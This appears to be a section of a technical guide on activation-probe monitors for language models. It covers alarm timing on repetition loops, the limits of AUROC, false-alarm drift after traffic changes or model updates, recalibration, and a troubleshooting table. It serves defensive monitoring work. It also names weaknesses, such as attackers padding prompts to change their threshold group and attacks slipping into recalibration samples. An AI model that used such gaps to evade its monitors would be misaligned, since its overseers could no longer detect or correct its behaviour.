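An alarm can come too late to prevent harm. De Negri and colleagues therefore designed PREWARN, an evaluation that compares a monitor's first alarm with the token where the failure begins. In their study of repetition loops, a language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its marks on the test responses.

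The next table shows results for ordinary linear probes at one selected layer per model. "Early" is the share of detected loops whose first alarm came before the loop began.

| Model | False-alarm limit | False alarms in the test | Loops detected | Early | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 1% | 1.4% | 98% | 43% | 38 tokens after the start |
| Apertus | 5% | 5.6% | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
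| Apertus | 10% | 10.7% | 100% | 75% | 253 tokens before |
| Llama | 1% | 1.2% | 97% | 18% | 250 tokens after |
| Llama | 5% | 5.4% | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Llama | 10% | 9.6% | 100% | 72% | 368 tokens before |
| Mistral | 1% | 1.5% | 89% | 8% | 300 tokens after |
| Mistral | 5% | 5.2% | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral | 10% | 9.3% | 99% | 38% | 57 tokens after |

False-alarm rates stayed close to their limits, and nearly every probe found nearly every loop, but the timing differed. On Llama, tightening the limit from 5% to 1% hardly changed the detection rate, but the alarm came late instead of early. An operator who measured the false-alarm rate at one threshold and the delay at another would therefore misjudge the monitor.

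On Mistral, the probe was no more likely to flag the 256 tokens before a loop than earlier tokens. De Negri's group suggests that the signal may be weak or absent until the loop begins. At the 5% setting, the probe's alarms came early on 26% of the loops it detected, a modest improvement over the 17% expected from randomly placed alarms.

All three probes had an AUROC above 0.99 for whole responses. A trivial rule that fires only when a response reaches the maximum length had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on each model, although by then the loop has used up all the remaining tokens. Such metrics use only a response's highest token score and ignore where it occurs. De Negri and colleagues rearranged the same probe scores in two ways. The AUROC was identical in both cases, but shuffling each response's scores made about 95% of first alarms early, while keeping only the highest score made 1 to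 2% early.

AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing among 27 ways of training the Apertus probe. The group ranked them on validation data and compared the rankings with the share of the 256 tokens before a loop that each probe flagged in the test. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship) was 0.33 when they ranked by AUROC and 0.94 when they ranked by the share of those tokens flagged on validation data.

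The group also trained small adapters in the layers below the probe to make the warning easier to read. At the 5% setting, the share of tokens flagged just before a loop more than doubled on every model. On Apertus, however, the share of early first alarms at the same layer rose only from 66% to 70%. Running the adapters also requires a second pass through those layers.

The probes may partly have learned to recognise response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes also flagged more tokens on healthy responses as these grew longer. The study covers only one kind of failure, so the timing results may not carry over to misuse or deception.

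When De Negri's group tried the same thresholds on competitive programming and medical questions, which were not in the probes' training data, false alarms fell to 0.3%. Early warnings also fell, from 66% to 46% on Apertus, 59% to 20% on Llama and 26% to 12% on Mistral. Someone who checked only the false-alarm rate would have thought the monitor had improved.

### When normal traffic changes

After calibration, new users may ask about different subjects or paste in longer documents, and the developer may update the model. Any of these changes can make the null hypothesis false for harmless responses.

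Corrections for multiple testing can't repair this, because they all need valid p-values or e-values. Suppose a readout's scores follow a normal distribution and new traffic raises their mean by one standard deviation. A threshold that used to flag 5% of normal responses now flags 26%, about five times as many. With 96 readouts and a 1% limit on the overall false-alarm rate, the Bonferroni threshold for each readout used to flag 0.0104% of normal responses and now flags 0.34%, about 32 times as many. The increase is larger because stricter thresholds lie further out in the tail, where the same shift multiplies the error more. If all the readouts shift this way, the upper bound on the overall false-alarm rate goes from 1% to 32%. A sequential monitor may also keep accumulating evidence of the harmless shift until it raises an alarm.

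The Gemini probes show that false-alarm rates can depend heavily on the type of traffic. Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose thresholds on ordinary traffic without coding requests and tested them on coding requests. One probe, which took the highest value of a moving average, fired on 1% of those short prompts but on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so its errors were not limited to very long prompts.

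An update to the model can change the scores even if the traffic stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, then applied twelve kinds of update to the models without changing the probes. There were 2,520 comparisons, one for each combination of model, update, layer, monitoring task and training sample. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning with small trained adapters did so in 43 to 54%.

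Across all updates, such drops affected 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information but only 8% for probes that distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan also measured detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the probe that detects harmful requests lost a median of 10 percentage points. These figures measure lost detection at a given false-alarm rate, so they don't show how many false alarms an unchanged threshold would raise after an update.

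New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, which suggests the signal had moved rather than disappeared. Duan found an easier repair that realigns the updated model's activations with the original ones and needs no labelled examples. In a targeted test, it repaired all 111 failing cases that needed it. An operator would still have to recheck the threshold, because realigned scores can separate good from bad examples well but have a different upper tail on normal traffic.

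### Recalibrating, splitting the budget and abstaining

When scores shift, operators can rerun the original calibration prompts through the current model. If those prompts now score differently, the cause is the model or its software; otherwise, the traffic has probably changed. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every fine-tuning by default, starting with those most likely to fail.

Recalibration on recent traffic restores the false-alarm rate if the new sample represents the traffic to come. Live traffic may contain attacks, though. If 1 response in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 299 has a 26% chance of including at least one. If the threshold is the highest score in the sample, it could then be the score of an attack, which would keep false alarms low but make the monitor miss similar attacks. With a larger sample, the threshold can be, say, the sixth-highest score, which a single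 attack affects much less.

Frequent recalibration can also make a slow, harmful change look normal. If the original calibration set is kept, reviewers can compare it with recent traffic and decide whether the difference is harmless before they accept new thresholds. Monthly recalibration takes more data too. To be 95% confident that all twelve thresholds in a year keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, each month needs 546 normal units, compared with 299 for a single threshold.

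With one threshold for all traffic, a small group of responses can have a much higher false-alarm rate than the overall rate. If 95% of responses are short with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and 5% are long with a rate of 10.5%, the overall rate is 1%. Separate thresholds can hold each group to 1%. The operator has to define the groups before seeing the scores, using something like prompt length or whether the model is using tools. Attackers can sometimes choose their group, for instance by padding a short prompt, so the operator also needs to measure the detection rate in each group.

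Small groups require collecting many more responses. If 1 response in 1,000 is very long, finding 299 normal responses of that length takes about 299,000 responses. Engineers could write or assemble long prompts instead, but these may not resemble what users send.

A new threshold can't make a poor readout informative. A probe by Kramár and colleagues, which weighted tokens by learned importance, missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. Training it on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3%, with a 1.2% false-alarm rate on such prompts, but was 22 times as expensive as the original training.

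When the monitor has to abstain because a group has too few normal units, the operator can send that group's responses to a slower classifier or have people review a random sample of them until there is enough data.

### Symptoms and likely causes

The causes below are starting points for an investigation, since the same symptom can come from a real attack.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
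|---|---|---|
| Nearly all taps raise alarms at once | A model update, a software error or a new kind of traffic | Rerun the original calibration prompts |
| Alarms become more common as responses get longer | Engineers calibrated single tokens or used shorter responses | Compare alarm rates by length and recalibrate on whole responses |
| There are no alarms at all | Too few calibration units, p-values that can't reach the limit, or a broken tap | Count the units and replay a known attack |
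| One readout causes most alarms | Rare extreme scores, or a feature that was inactive during calibration | Inspect that readout's scores on normal traffic |
| One group of users or tasks causes most alarms | A single threshold for different kinds of traffic | Calculate the false-alarm rate for each group |
| The replay exceeds a limit that calibration met | Related calibration units, or a replay from a different population | Regroup the data by user or task and compare the two samples |
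| A sequential monitor eventually fires on every long normal run | Bets that are not fair given the joint history | Replay long runs from the calibration period |
| AUROC is high but the monitor detects little | A few normal units have extreme scores | Measure detection at the chosen threshold |
| The monitor finds failures only after they begin | Engineers chose the probe by its score on whole responses | Compare the first alarm with the start of the failure |
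| The general alarm fires but the monitor names no tap | Weak evidence spread over many readouts | See whether the evidence is strong enough to name a block |
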